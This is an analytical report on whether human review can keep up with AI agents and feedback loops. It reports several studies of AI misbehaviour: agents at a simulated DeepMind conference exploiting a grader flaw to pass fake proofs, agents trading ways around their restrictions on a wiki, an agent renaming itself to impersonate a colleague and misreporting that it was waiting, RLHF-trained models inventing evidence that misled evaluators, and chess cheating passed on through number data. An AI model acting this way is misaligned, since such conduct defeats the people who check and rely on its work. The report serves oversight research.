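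In 94.9% of the stages that followed a failure, the agent never noticed the earlier error. When agents did notice one, they repaired it in 34 of 50 cases, so detection was the larger problem. Their own tests helped little. Although 73.8% of stages ended with a passing self-test, only 52.7% of those stages passed the researchers' hidden tests for new behaviour, barely more than the 50.4% for all stages. A person might therefore have made a large difference just by reporting that a stage had failed.

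*EvoCode-Bench* (Shen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives a rough idea of how much perfect correction between rounds could help. Most of the agents tested scored 22 to 40 points higher when the researchers replaced all earlier work with a correct version before each round. Part of that gap comes from the scoring, because an agent working on its own code received zero for every round after its first failure.

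Code can deteriorate without failing a test. *SlopCodeBench* (2026) found that the code's structure got worse in 77% of long runs. In one run, Claude Opus 4.7 expanded a program's main function from 38 lines to 240 over eight stages, partly by adding near-identical blocks where it could have written one shared function. Each addition was small, so a reviewer who saw only one change at a time might have approved them all.

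### A scoring trick at a simulated conference

Agents working in a group can copy each other's errors. *A Case Study on Emergent Cheating and Whistleblowing in Autonomous Research Swarms*, from Google DeepMind, describes how fast this can happen. According to Clark (2026), in *Import AI 472*, the company set 100 Gemini 3.1 Pro agents to work on 71 mathematics problems at a simulated conference. A program graded their proofs and placed every accepted one in a shared library. The agents could also send private messages and post on a public board. The company instructed them not to cheat, on penalty of zero credit.

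In the first 57 minutes, the agents solved 37 problems. One agent then found a flaw in the grader that let it pass off an unproved statement as a proof. The accepted fakes appeared in the library, where other agents studied and copied them, and within 27 minutes the group had "solved" the remaining 34 problems, about one every 48 seconds. Fourteen agents used the trick, five of them after first refusing. If its use grew exponentially from one agent to fourteen over those 27 minutes, the number of agents using it doubled about every seven minutes.

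Another 24 agents objected. Some posted warnings, one stopped work in protest and several reported the bug to the organisers. Nobody was monitoring the complaints channel. The researchers read the messages only after the run, according to The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway*. Like the expert testers of GPT-4o, the agents who noticed the error had no power to stop it. They could not remove a false proof from the library or formally dispute it.

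The conference's rules also favoured cheating. Each problem went to the first agent with an accepted proof, so honest agents kept losing problems they were still working on. One agent saw others go unpunished and concluded that the threat in its instructions was a bluff. The remaining 62 agents never noticed the trick.

A person watching the complaints could probably have limited the damage by closing the library, the main route by which the trick spread. Closing every channel would also have stopped the honest agents from using the library and messages to discover the fraud and warn one another. The behaviour recurred in independent runs, but one experiment with a single model and a strong incentive to finish first cannot show how common it would be elsewhere.

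Clark describes a similar exchange on the public internet in June 2026. Agents that identified themselves as OpenAI's made about 18,000 posts on an obscure German wiki, trading answers and ways around their restrictions while working on a web-search task. Their activity fell sharply a day after OpenAI found out, probably because the company intervened.

### Where to place a human check

The timing of a check determines what a reviewer can still undo. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent in a simulated software company that had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where to find some code. The agent renamed its account "Alex Turner", sent the question to a different colleague and reported for 81 turns that it was waiting for a reply. When the run ended after 22 minutes, the agent had copied no code and its account was still named "Alex Turner".

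A person who approved every step could have refused the renaming. But only two of the agent's 98 actions, the renaming and the message, changed anything outside the agent itself. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) recommends concentrating checks before consequential actions that are hard to reverse, which in this run might have meant two approvals instead of 98. Someone has to identify those actions in advance, though, and renaming an account may not look important. The agent also has to wait for the answer. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) warns that if an agent continues while a review is pending, a rejection may arrive after it has already built on the disputed action.

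A check at a milestone, such as after the message was sent, could still have restored the account name and prevented most of the waiting, but it could not have unsent the message. Milestone checks therefore suit work that stays in a private workspace until someone approves it. *MarkovSim* (2026), a system for engineering simulations, paused for review at 134 checkpoints over 18 runs. Its "proxy engineer" approved the work at 79.9% of them and made 27 corrections, all of which concerned the engineering problem, such as the direction of a load, rather than the software.

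The reviewer also has to decide how much to tell the agent. Wang, Wu and colleagues distinguish four levels of feedback between stages: explaining how to fix a failure, pointing out the faulty behaviour, saying only whether the stage passed, and saying nothing. *FeatureArc* tested only the last, so it cannot show how much each level would help.

Milestones probably need to come early. Wang, Wen and colleagues had an AI model analyse 95 failed runs of several multi-agent systems. The median fault entered 18% of the way through the run, and the median delay before the failure became visible was 67% of the run's length. In 72% of runs, the record contained evidence against the error before the failure, but in 88% of those runs no agent acted on it. A person reading the record at a milestone might have acted on that evidence.

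A check at the end can still reject a document or a piece of code, although the time spent on it is lost. It cannot reverse a payment or take back a message, and if the agent has already released the code to users, the check can only document what happened. Restarting from an earlier point also requires a saved state. *RippleCP* (2026) found that, for coding agents, having any saved state mattered far more than where in the run it came from.

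Restoring an agent's saved state would have been enough in only 35 of the 95 failed runs. In 56, the fault was in a plan or policy that the agent would have followed again, so a reviewer would also have had to change it.

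## How well people detect errors in AI output, and how the loop changes their judgement

A reviewer at the right point in a task still has to recognise the error. The detection rates in the running model so far, such as 60%, have been invented and constant from round to round. Rates measured in experiments are often lower, differ widely between tasks, and change as models and people adapt to each other.

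### Detection before and after RLHF

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether RLHF makes wrong answers harder to recognise in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. They hired 35 people, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, to judge a model's answers to questions about long passages. The model picked one of two options and argued for it, and each evaluator had three minutes to decide which option was right. Ten students with Python experience had ten minutes to decide whether a model-written program was correct, and could run it on their own test inputs. Evaluators earned more money for correct judgements, and did not know whether an output came from the model before or after RLHF.

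Wen and colleagues designed the training rewards to imitate human judgement. For the questions, they used two reward models, one fitted to people's judgements on this task and one to general preferences from Chatbot Arena. They rewarded a program if it passed the two simplest tests in the dataset, because evaluators in a pilot study had typically tried two or three simple tests.

| Task and reward | Change in approval | Evaluators' error rate | Wrong outputs approved |
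|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, task-specific reward | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Questions, general reward | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | up 18.3 points |

People approved more of the outputs after RLHF, but correctness barely changed. The last column covers only problems that the model got wrong both before and after training, so a change in which problems it failed does not explain the increase.

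With the task-specific reward, evaluators caught 59% of wrong answers before RLHF and 35% afterwards. In the running model with g = 1.2, if reviewers examine 40% of the output, the loop gain would be 0.92 at the 59% detection rate and 1.03 at the 35% rate. The evaluators' overall error rate was 58.5%, which is worse than chance.

After RLHF, the question-answering model gave selective or invented evidence for wrong answers, or arguments that were consistent but false. Generated programs became harder to read and contained fewer of the common mistakes that people look for, and some faulty programs passed every test the evaluators wrote. The reward reflected what people can check in a few minutes, so training favoured outputs that passed those checks, although nobody had trained the models to deceive.

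The models had only 7 billion parameters and are now far out of date, and the evaluators worked under tight time limits. The exact rates are therefore weak evidence about current systems, but any reward based on hurried judgement could have the same effect.

### Silent defects in an agent's code

Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, tested how well people oversee a coding agent that edits files itself. Thirty-six people with at least basic Python skills each completed six short tasks. The agent's code was correct in two tasks and visibly failed the automatic checks in another two. In the remaining two, it passed the checks but had a silent defect, such as a mistake in an unusual case. The researchers warned participants in the instructions that code could pass the checks and still be wrong.

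Participants caught and fixed 28% of the silent defects in the first half of the session and 51% in the second half, after seeing how their first three solutions had performed. The improvement may have come from this feedback, from practice, or from both. Success on individual tasks ranged from 8% to 75%, so a single detection rate would be misleading even for short Python functions.

More skilled programmers caught more of the defects. Self-rated beginners caught 17%, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, although the beginner and advanced groups had only six and seven members. Experience with AI agents had no measurable effect.

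Participants were usually confident even when they missed a defect, rating their confidence in the solution at 4 or 5 out of 5 in 79% of those cases. The time they spent was a better indicator. They averaged 10.8 minutes on tasks where they caught the defect and 5.8 minutes where they missed it, though some of the extra time presumably went on the repair. When they caught the defect, they also spent a larger share of their time not typing (62% against 43%), which is consistent with reading and thinking. A company that judges reviewers by their visible activity could therefore overlook the careful ones.

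### Automation bias and rare errors

Automation bias is the tendency to accept an automated system's suggestion even when it is wrong. *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* (Glickman and Sharot, 2024) measured how readily people defer to an AI. Participants saw 12 faces for half a second, judged whether the average expression was more sad or more happy, and then saw a judgement of the same faces from either an AI or a person. They changed their answer in 33% of disagreements with an AI and 11% of disagreements with a person.

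Much of the difference came from the label. People changed their own answer in 32% of disagreements when the researchers presented human answers as an AI's, and in 17% when the researchers presented the AI's answers as a person's.

Rare errors make this tendency harder to resist, because nearly all of a reviewer's experience then supports trusting the system. One user told Dissanayake and colleagues that they checked an AI's work at first but became "mindless" once it was doing a good job. In the programming experiment, people caught 12 of 24 silent defects when the previous task had failed visibly. When one correct task came between the visible failure and the silent defect, they caught 1 of 11. The second figure comes from only six people, so the size of the drop is very uncertain.

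Skipping checks can also be reasonable. Suppose a careful check takes five extra minutes. If one change in three contains a defect, as in this experiment, careful checking takes 15 extra minutes for each defect present. If one change in 100 does, it takes more than eight hours. But if reviewers check less carefully as the AI improves, this can cancel out much of the improvement. For example, if the error rate falls from 10% to 2% while the detection rate falls from 80% to 20%, the share of output with an uncaught error falls only from 2% to 1.6%.

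Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, list what human overseers of high-risk systems are expected to do under Article 14 of the EU's AI Act: watch for anomalies, interpret the output, override or reverse it where necessary, and stay alert to automation bias. They object that such governance rules rarely account for whether a person can realistically do all this at every decision.

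### Traits hidden in training data

Even a perfectly attentive reviewer would miss an error that leaves no visible trace in the output. In subliminal learning, a model picks up a trait by training on another model's output that appears unrelated to the trait. Cloud and colleagues first described the effect, and *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models* (van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría, 2026) repeated their main experiment.

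The researchers told one copy of a model, the teacher, to love an animal or public figure, and then had it continue sequences of numbers. A filter kept only correctly formatted lists of numbers. A second copy, the student, trained on 10,000 of the remaining sequences, while a control student trained on numbers from a model with no such instruction. Both students then answered neutral questions about their preferences. In the most striking case, the control student mentioned Donald Trump in about 0.06% of its answers, and the student whose teacher had been told to love Trump did so in about 78%.

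The researchers trained a simple classifier to distinguish number sequences written by a teacher model that preferred pandas from control sequences. Given one of each, it would pick the right one 53% of the time, barely better than guessing. A person would presumably do no better, so the detection rate is close to zero however much of the data people read.

The effect was almost absent in one of the three models tested, Ministral-8B, and another became less likely to name elephants, dogs or tigers after training on numbers from teachers that favoured them. The effect is also stronger when teacher and student share an origin. Cloud and colleagues found no transfer from GPT-4.1 to a Qwen model. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) found transfer between different models, but it was much weaker. When teacher and student were copies of the same small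 model, 97% of students ended up with a stronger preference than any control student, and the median increase among them was 35 percentage points. When the two models had different starting weights and had seen their original training data in a different order, 19% did, and the median increase was under 1 point.

Researchers disagree about how much subliminal learning depends on the training method. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) attribute it to LoRA, a method that saves computation by training a small add-on and leaving the model's original weights unchanged. In their experiments, the effect vanished when they trained all the weights, and it usually required the same standing instructions in training and testing. One student model mentioned wolves in 50% of its answers with matching instructions but in 13% with none, close to the untrained model's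 9%. However, Tang and colleagues observed transfer in a small model after training all its weights, so LoRA is not always necessary.

Subliminal transfer can also pass on traits more serious than a favourite animal. In *Beyond Owls* (Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues, 2026), the teacher was a model that always tried to cheat at chess when it faced a program it could not beat fairly. Students trained only on the teacher's number sequences tried to cheat in 58% of games, compared with 11% for the original model. In every experiment, the student showed the trait less strongly than its teacher. That corresponds to a loop gain below 1, so the trait would probably fade over repeated rounds of subliminal transfer alone, but a reward that favoured it could keep it going.

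Developers can find a trait that a student model has picked up from another model's data by testing the student's behaviour, if they know what to test for. Filtering the data for a known fault, as OpenAI did with mentions of goblins, may not remove the whole habit if the next model is closely related to the one that wrote the data. With a record of which model wrote each part of the data, developers would at least know where to look.

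### People who adopt an AI's bias

A reviewer's own standards can also change. Glickman and Sharot's main experiment followed a bias from people to an AI and back to people. Exactly half of the groups of faces were more sad than happy, but the first 50 participants answered "more sad" 53% of the time. An image classifier trained on their answers gave that answer 65% of the time. A new group of 50 people answered "more sad" 49.9% of the time before working with the classifier, and 61% of the time by the last block of trials with it.

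These people answered before seeing the classifier's answer for the same faces, so they had learned its bias rather than copying its answers. In one pass through the loop, the bias nearly quadrupled, from about 3 percentage points to 11. It could not keep growing at that rate, because the largest possible bias in this task is 50 points. In a parallel experiment with people in place of the classifier, the bias did not grow.

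Most of the growth in bias came from training the classifier on inconsistent answers. When labels contain little information about the faces, a classifier can still improve its score by favouring the more common label. Glickman and Sharot confirmed this with artificial labels. A classifier trained on labels that were accurate except for a 3-point bias towards "more sad" showed the same 3-point bias, while one trained on random labels with that bias answered "more sad" every time. Raters who become less consistent as they tire may therefore increase a model's bias without becoming more biased themselves.

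Working with an AI can also make people more accurate. In another task, participants estimated what percentage of moving dots were going to the right. After they worked with an accurate algorithm, the average error of their independent estimates fell from 15.0 to 13.5 percentage points. An algorithm that overestimated by about 25 points shifted their estimates by about 2 points in the same direction, and by about 5 points in a longer test. Participants believed that the accurate algorithm had influenced them more than the biased one, although the two effects were equally large.

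These were quick judgements of unfamiliar material, and an expert's opinion of a contract or a program may be harder to change. But Glickman and Sharot also found an effect with Stable Diffusion, a commercial image generator. When they asked it for pictures of financial managers, 85% of the results showed White men. People who saw these pictures became more likely to pick a White man from a set of photographs as the probable financial manager.

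### Tastes that drift towards the output

The convergence result of Yi and colleagues assumes that the judge's belief stays where it is. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences* analyses what happens when people's tastes also move towards what the model produces:

next taste = (1 − a) × present taste + a × average features of the new output

Here *a* is the speed at which people adapt, on a scale from 0 to 1. An output's score depends on how well its features match people's current tastes, and people choose among outputs according to the Bradley–Terry model.

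This drift strengthens the amplification in the earlier example of two writing styles. The confident style counts as +1 and the cautious style as −1, and people start with a taste of 0.1, which gives the same gap in score as before, 0.2. With fixed tastes, the confident style went from half of all answers to 88% in ten rounds. If tastes instead move a tenth of the way towards the output in every round, it reaches 98%. Raters choose the confident style in 55% of direct comparisons at first and in 72% after ten rounds.

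The model's initial output can even outweigh people's original preferences. Suppose the first model writes confidently only 20% of the time, while people slightly prefer that style. If their tastes stay fixed, ten rounds of selection raise the share of confident answers to 65%. If their tastes drift with exposure, seeing so many cautious answers reverses the preference by the second round, and after ten rounds only about 1% of answers are confident.

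The paper proves a general version of this lock-in for training only on selected output. Any distinct output can take over permanently if it starts with a large enough share and people's tastes are close enough to it. All other output then shrinks by at least a constant factor per round, until the model produces a single output. By then people have come to like that output best, so a satisfaction survey would not reveal a problem.

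Enough reference data in every round can prevent lock-in, so that the model and people's tastes settle at the same final state wherever they started. In the example, evenly split reference data does this when it makes up more than half of each round's training data. If it makes up only a quarter, the loop still ends at about 84:16 or 16:84, depending on where it began. Since tastes follow the output, whoever selects the reference data also influences what people will eventually prefer.

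The rule for how tastes change is an assumption, and tastes could change much faster for some users and products than for others. The paper does cite evidence that biased AI writing assistants can shift users' opinions. If tastes change quickly, a developer might get more independent judgements from raters who have seen little of the model's output.

### The skills that reviewers need

To review code, people must be able to read it, find its faults and understand the concepts behind it. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) tested whether people still acquire these abilities when an AI helps them. They gave 52 developers two tasks using a Python library that was new to them, and randomly assigned each developer to work with or without an AI assistant. Everyone then took a quiz without AI.

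Techzine's *AI coding tools hinder skill development, research shows* reports that developers who had used AI averaged 50% on the quiz, compared with 67% for those who had not, and were particularly weak at debugging. The AI users were not significantly faster on average, partly because some spent a long time writing questions to the assistant. Shen and Tamkin think the developers without AI learned more because they ran into errors and had to resolve them alone.

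How people used the assistant seemed to matter more than whether they had one. Those who had it write everything, relied on it more and more, or had it do their debugging averaged between 24% and 39%. Those who asked only conceptual questions averaged 65%, and those who requested explanations along with the code averaged 68%. People who generated code and then asked questions until they understood it did best, averaging 86%. But each group was small, and participants chose their own approach, so more motivated learners may have asked better questions.

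Using an agent can also leave people with a poor understanding of their own project. In *(Im)Paired Programming*, Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026) had 54 computer science students build a small web game, either with an agent that edited their files or with a chatbot that offered only short, generic pieces of code. The students with the agent built the game faster and more accurately, but correctly answered far fewer questions about their own code. All the students then had to extend their games without the agent, and those who had used it did little better than the others, despite starting from better code. They had been able to review every edit, but those who accepted edits automatically tended to understand less. Most students still preferred the agent.

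Neither experiment shows that experienced people lose skills they already have, because both tested learning or understanding within a single session. Knowledge built up over a career may fade slowly or not at all.

Other evidence is more favourable to AI. In *Perceived Differences in Activity and Experience* (2026), developers reported that finding bugs and solving hard problems independently were practically unchanged when they worked with AI. They also reported less deep focus and less use of debuggers, and said they lost track more often of what their code was supposed to do. In *To Boldly Go Where No One Has Gone Before*, Choudhuri (2026) surveyed 331 Microsoft developers. Of these, 37% described taking on work that had previously been beyond them, and some described learning new skills with AI. Self-reports are weak evidence here, since the participants in *Looks Fine to Me* were confident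 about code whose defects they had missed. But *Repair as Representational Work* (2026) also cites a study of 69 learners aged 10 to 17 in which access to a code generator did not harm learning.

### When approvals become training data

Mitchell and colleagues combine these findings into a broader argument that "oversight degrades the overseer". Agents produce plans, actions and explanations faster than anyone can follow, and they repeatedly ask for permission, so people begin to approve without reading closely. People also do less of the underlying work, so they lose practice and awareness of what is going on. In 1983, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge called this an irony of automation: the more a system can do, the less prepared its operator is to step in when it fails.

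A feedback loop forms if developers treat approvals as evidence of success. A tired reviewer may approve a plan because it reads well. Training on such approvals favours confident summaries and simplified plans that are easy to skim, which makes careful review less likely. In an experiment by Wen and colleagues, training on a reward that imitated limited human checks made errors harder to catch, which supports one step of this argument. Mitchell and colleagues present the complete loop as a possibility, and the studies of skill do not test it.

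In the running model, such a loop would look healthy at first. Suppose review initially holds the loop gain at 0.84, as in the original example with 60% detection. If the detection rate then falls by a tenth of its value each round, a developer who counted errors would see them fall until the gain passes 1, after six rounds.

The paper proposes remedies for both the software and the workplace:

- **Interfaces:** ask reviewers to record their own judgement before they see the agent's, and request approval only for decisions that need human judgement, with related changes grouped together.
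- **Monitoring:** plant known errors to measure what reviewers catch, and check whether they spend less time on each review while approving just as much.
- **Practice and workload:** have reviewers regularly do the underlying work without AI, and give them breaks, rotations and shared shifts.
- **Incentives:** keep the reviewer's role separate from anyone who benefits from approval, and remove targets that reward volume. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) likewise warns about productivity targets that reward quick acceptance.

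Some of these remedies would address only part of the problem. Recording a judgement first can stop the AI's answer from influencing that decision, but Glickman and Sharot's participants always answered first and still absorbed the AI's bias over time. Planted errors directly measure the detection rate, but only for faults that someone thought to plant. They also make errors less rare, which may help reviewers stay alert. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that monitoring reviewers is a form of workplace surveillance, and that users may dislike systems designed to slow them down.

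Mitchell and colleagues argue that how people adapted to search engines is a poor guide to how they will adapt to agents. A search engine returns documents for a person to evaluate, whereas an agent takes actions that a person has to authorise while the work is under way. They also doubt that people can adapt as fast as agents improve. Better explanations might help, but they can also be wrong, and can increase trust where it isn't deserved. Better training may not remove the need for oversight either, because if it depends on human preferences, it inherits the raters' weaknesses.

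Some evidence suggests that people can adapt when they find out what they missed. In *Looks Fine to Me*, detection nearly doubled after participants saw the results of their earlier work, while general experience with agents made no difference. In *When AI Is Wrong on Purpose* (2026), students who worked with deliberately faulty AI code reported practising how to read, trace and repair it. Ordinary work seldom provides such clear feedback, because a reviewer who approves a silent defect may never hear about it.

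## Whether review capacity keeps up with the volume and speed of output

Reviewers can only catch errors in work they examine, and AI tools have increased the amount of work much faster than many organisations have added reviewers. In the running model, this lowers coverage even if every reviewer works as hard and as well as before. In the original example, the loop gain was 1.2 without review, and 50% coverage with a 60% detection rate reduced it to 0.84. If output doubles and reviewers still examine the same number of items, coverage falls to 25% and the gain rises to 1.2 × (1 − 0.25 × 0.6) = 1.02, so errors grow by 2% per round instead of shrinking by 16%.

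Reviewers could keep coverage at 50% by spending half as long on each item. The gain would then stay below 1 only if they still caught more than a third of the errors in the items they reviewed.

Speed has a similar effect. If people review only every n rounds, an error grows by a factor of gⁿ between reviews, where g is the gain without review. Each review must therefore remove more than 1 − g⁻ⁿ of all errors to stop the growth. At g = 1.2 the requirement rises quickly:

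| Rounds between reviews | Share of all errors to catch | Coverage needed if reviewers catch 60% of what they examine |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 17% | 28% |
| 2 | 31% | 51% |
| 5 | 60% | almost 100% |
| 10 | 84% | impossible |

Cursor's Composer can update every five hours. At that rate, a weekly review would come about once every 33 rounds and would have to catch 99.8% of errors. The calculation also assumes that reviewers can still remove an error after several rounds, which OpenAI could not easily do with the goblins in GPT-5.5.

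Software provides the best evidence on how much output gets reviewed, because code-hosting platforms record who reviewed each change, when, and with what comments. A codebase that agents keep building on is also a feedback loop.

### A company that doubled its output

In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company set a goal of doubling engineers' output within a year with the help of AI. The measure was the number of pull requests (proposed code changes) each engineer merged into the company's code per month. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests at this company from January 2024 to April 2026.

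The average active developer opened 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026. AI use explains at least a 1.5-fold increase, by the researchers' estimate, and possibly all of it. The company's total volume grew 3.1-fold, but the number of people reviewing grew only 1.5-fold, so the load per reviewer doubled. Review changed as follows:

| Share of pull requests with | Before the growth | By April 2026 |
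|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review with a written comment | 39% | 21% |
| Only silent human approval | about 50% | about 50% |
| An automated review | 19% | 84% |

Within months of the announcement, automated review covered more of the output than human review did. It clearly replaced some human review, but this doesn't show how well it finds errors.

People still did more reviewing in total than before. These shares and the growth in volume suggest that the number of pull requests with a written human comment rose by about two thirds. The number that no person reviewed rose about ninefold. The median reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout, but the number they approved without comment roughly doubled.

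The effect on errors depends on how carefully reviewers read the code they approve without comment. Suppose, as before, that g is 1.2 and reviewers catch 60% of errors in what they read. If they read the code they approve without comment as carefully as the rest, the fall in coverage from 89% to 68% raises the loop gain from 0.56 to 0.71, and errors still fade. If they don't read it at all, only reviews with comments can catch errors. Coverage then falls from 39% to 21%, and the gain rises from 0.92 to 1.05, so errors grow. The two cases look the same in the company's records, because a careful reader who finds nothing wrong leaves the same record as someone who just clicks "approve".

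### What stable revert rates show

He and colleagues looked for signs that more defects were getting through. Reverts, which are changes that undo an earlier change, declined slightly as a share of all pull requests. The researchers also checked whether developers had to repair AI-written code soon after merging it. Developers were more likely to open a bug fix in the same repository within a week of merging an AI-written change than after merging other changes, but their likelihood of opening a new feature rose by almost as much. The increase in bug fixes therefore seems to reflect more activity overall rather than more mistakes to repair.

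This is evidence against a sudden collapse in quality. In a hypothetical example, 10% of changes contain a defect, reviewers catch 60% of those, and the company later notices and reverts a quarter of the rest. Reverts then equal 1% of all changes. If the reviewers' detection rate fell to 30% and nothing replaced the lost checks, reverts would rise to 1.75%.

However, a revert happens only when someone notices a defect and undoes the change instead of patching it. Rapid growth in volume also dilutes the revert rate, because reverts come later than the changes they undo. Bug fixes per developer grew about 2.6-fold with AI use, compared with 1.8-fold for all pull requests, but the data do not show whether the extra fixes addressed old defects or new ones. None of these measures captures code that works today but is becoming harder to maintain, a decline that *SlopCodeBench* found in long runs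 by coding agents. The results from He and colleagues therefore do not rule out slower damage or undiscovered defects.

The company is also an unusually favourable case, with many new repositories and unlimited budgets for AI tools. The study covers only this company, so others may have responded differently to a similar increase in output.

### Review in public AI projects

*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) uses review data from 2,135 public GitHub repositories belonging to 224 organisations that develop AI. It compares the first three months of 2024, before coding agents were common, with October 2025 to June 2026. It counts a change as reviewed if someone other than the change's author formally reviewed it within eight weeks.

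| Type of merged change | Human review rate, early 2024 | Human review rate, June 2026 | Comments per 1,000 lines in June 2026, relative to ordinary changes in early 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No detected AI use | 77–78% | 79% | 46% |
| Detected AI use | none detected | 71% | 36% |
| Bulk accounts | about 50% | 20% | 20% |

The 42 bulk accounts each merged at least 300 changes in one quarter. Their share of merged changes rose from 4.7% to 15.2%. Bodkin and colleagues identified them by volume alone, so some may use conventional automation instead of AI. The gap between changes with and without detected AI use disappears when the researchers weight projects by number of contributors instead of number of changes. The gap may therefore reflect a few busy projects with little review more than a general tendency to neglect AI-written code.

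The three groups' combined monthly figures imply that people reviewed about 77% of merged changes in March 2024 and 68% in June 2026. But among the 332 repositories active throughout the study, the rate was 77% at the start and 78% at the end. The overall decline comes from projects that became active later.

Comments per line also declined in established projects, partly because the code changes under review grew longer. The average reviewed change without detected AI use grew from about 370 lines to 600, while the average number of comments on it fell from about 1.45 to 1.1. Comments per line therefore fell by more than half, but comments per change fell by only a quarter. The line count includes automatically generated files, which reviewers may have good reason to skip.

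A recorded human review can also involve little judgement of the code. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) studied pull requests written by AI agents in popular GitHub repositories, those with at least 100 stars. About 61% received no review, and only 16% had a human reviewer. In repositories where the researchers could compare agents' pull requests with human-written ones, people helped review about 30% of each kind. But about 26% of their comments on agents' work were instructions to an AI agent, such as telling it to fix an error, compared with under 2% on human-written work. The remaining comments included brief remarks such as "thanks".

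These results look very different from the 71% review rate for AI-assisted changes in AI companies' projects, partly because Bodkin and colleagues counted only merged changes in projects run by prominent organisations. Any coverage figure therefore depends heavily on which changes and reviews it includes.

Even a perfect count of review comments would measure reviewers' attention, not the share of faults they catch. Reviewers may comment less because they are rushed, the code has improved, or an automated tool has already raised the obvious points. They may also leave many comments about style and miss a serious fault.

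### The argument that review becomes nominal

Naito (2026), in *Flow-by-Flow*, argues that overload eventually turns review into a formality. Proper review is possible only if

V × L ≤ C

where V is the number of items submitted in a period, L is the reviewer time that each one needs, and C is the total reviewer time available. If V × L persistently exceeds C, some items get no review or each gets less time than it needs, so reviewers detect a smaller share of errors.

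The number of errors that reviewers find may not show that review is falling behind output. If 1,000 items contain 100 errors and reviewers catch 60%, they find 60 and miss 40. If volume then doubles at the same error rate and reviewers catch only 30%, they still find 60 errors but miss 140, more than three times as many as before. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) calls this kind of overload "oversight saturation" and warns that it can go unnoticed long before a specific failure gets through.

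A study of patent examiners, cited by Naito, provides some evidence that time pressure weakens review. Examiners whose promotions left them with fewer hours per application searched less for earlier inventions and granted more patents, and those patents were less likely to be valid on average.

If the workload grows by a constant percentage each year and review capacity grows more slowly, hiring more reviewers only postpones a shortage. Suppose reviewers have twice the time they need, capacity is fixed and the workload grows by 30% a year. They will run out of time after log 2 / log 1.3, or 2.6 years. Each doubling of the number of reviewers adds another 2.6 years. Halving the growth rate to 15% at the start extends the original period to about five years. At the company that He and colleagues studied, the load per reviewer doubled in little more than a year, so the same spare capacity would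 have lasted about that long.

Naito recommends limiting how much work enters review. Some institutions already do this. In 2026, the preprint server arXiv limited each person to two submissions a month. Such limits cap the number of items per submitter, but the items may still become longer or harder to judge.

The argument applies only where errors can cause severe harm, people are accountable for catching them, no mechanical test can establish correctness, and anyone can submit work. Software companies meet these conditions only in part, since tests can check some of the code and managers can decide how many agents to run. Review capacity might also grow by a constant percentage, perhaps because AI helps reviewers work faster, in which case overload would be inevitable only if the workload grew at a higher rate. Naito describes the constraint as an uncalibrated hypothesis, so it does not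 predict when review in a particular organisation will fail.

### When unreviewed work has to wait

Overloaded reviewers can also let work wait instead of approving it carelessly. In a survey of 239 software practitioners, *Plausible Is Not Enough* (2026) found that most respondents said they initially trusted AI-written pull requests less than human-written ones and were more likely to withhold approval when unsure. These answers are self-reported, but there is some evidence of similar behaviour in practice. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which people went through 11.8% more rounds of review for AI-generated code. He et al. found that AI-written changes took about 20% longer to go from first human review to merging or closing than similarly sized changes by the same author in the same month.

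If software has to wait for people, a large increase in code should produce a much smaller increase in finished products. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) found this pattern among more than 100,000 GitHub developers. It compared developers who adopted AI tools with similar developers a year earlier. The table shows the estimated combined effect of code completion, interactive agents and autonomous agents.

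| Stage of production | Output relative to no AI use |
|---|---|
| Lines of code changed | 17.3 times |
| Files changed | 3.9 times |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases | 1.3 times |

The estimate for releases leaves out autonomous agents, which could not publish releases themselves. AI also tends to write longer code, which inflates the figure in the first row. But the gains also shrink at later stages, where code length matters less.

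Demirer and colleagues explain the pattern with a model in which each stage combines the previous stage's output with human effort. If the previous stage produces A times as much and human effort stays the same, their best-fitting version gives

increase in output = [0.75 × A⁻³ + 0.25]^(−1/3)

With A = 2, the next stage produces 1.43 times as much. However large A becomes, it never produces more than 1.59 times as much, because people cannot process the additional material.

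The researchers fitted this deliberately simple model only to code-completion tools. Its "human effort" includes design, testing and decisions about what to release as well as review, so the results do not show that review is the main bottleneck. The study also has little direct information about software quality. The number of new apps increased in three of the four marketplaces it examined, but total use of newly released apps did not increase in any of them, perhaps because the extra apps were poor or users had not found them.

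When output outpaces review, making work wait limits errors much better than letting review coverage fall. If each round of a loop waits for its review, coverage and the gain per round stay the same. In the running example, the gain remains 0.84 and the loop completes fewer rounds per month. This protection disappears if agents keep building on work that is still waiting for review.

At the company with the output target, work queued for review for a time. Among pull requests that received a written human comment, the slowest tenth initially took at least 63 hours from first commit to completion. This threshold peaked at about 114 hours and was still around 73 in 2026. The threshold for all pull requests peaked at about 66 hours and then fell, mainly because more changes skipped careful human review. The target counted merged changes, so skipping review helped the company meet it, and any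 resulting harm was not counted.

### Choosing what to review by risk

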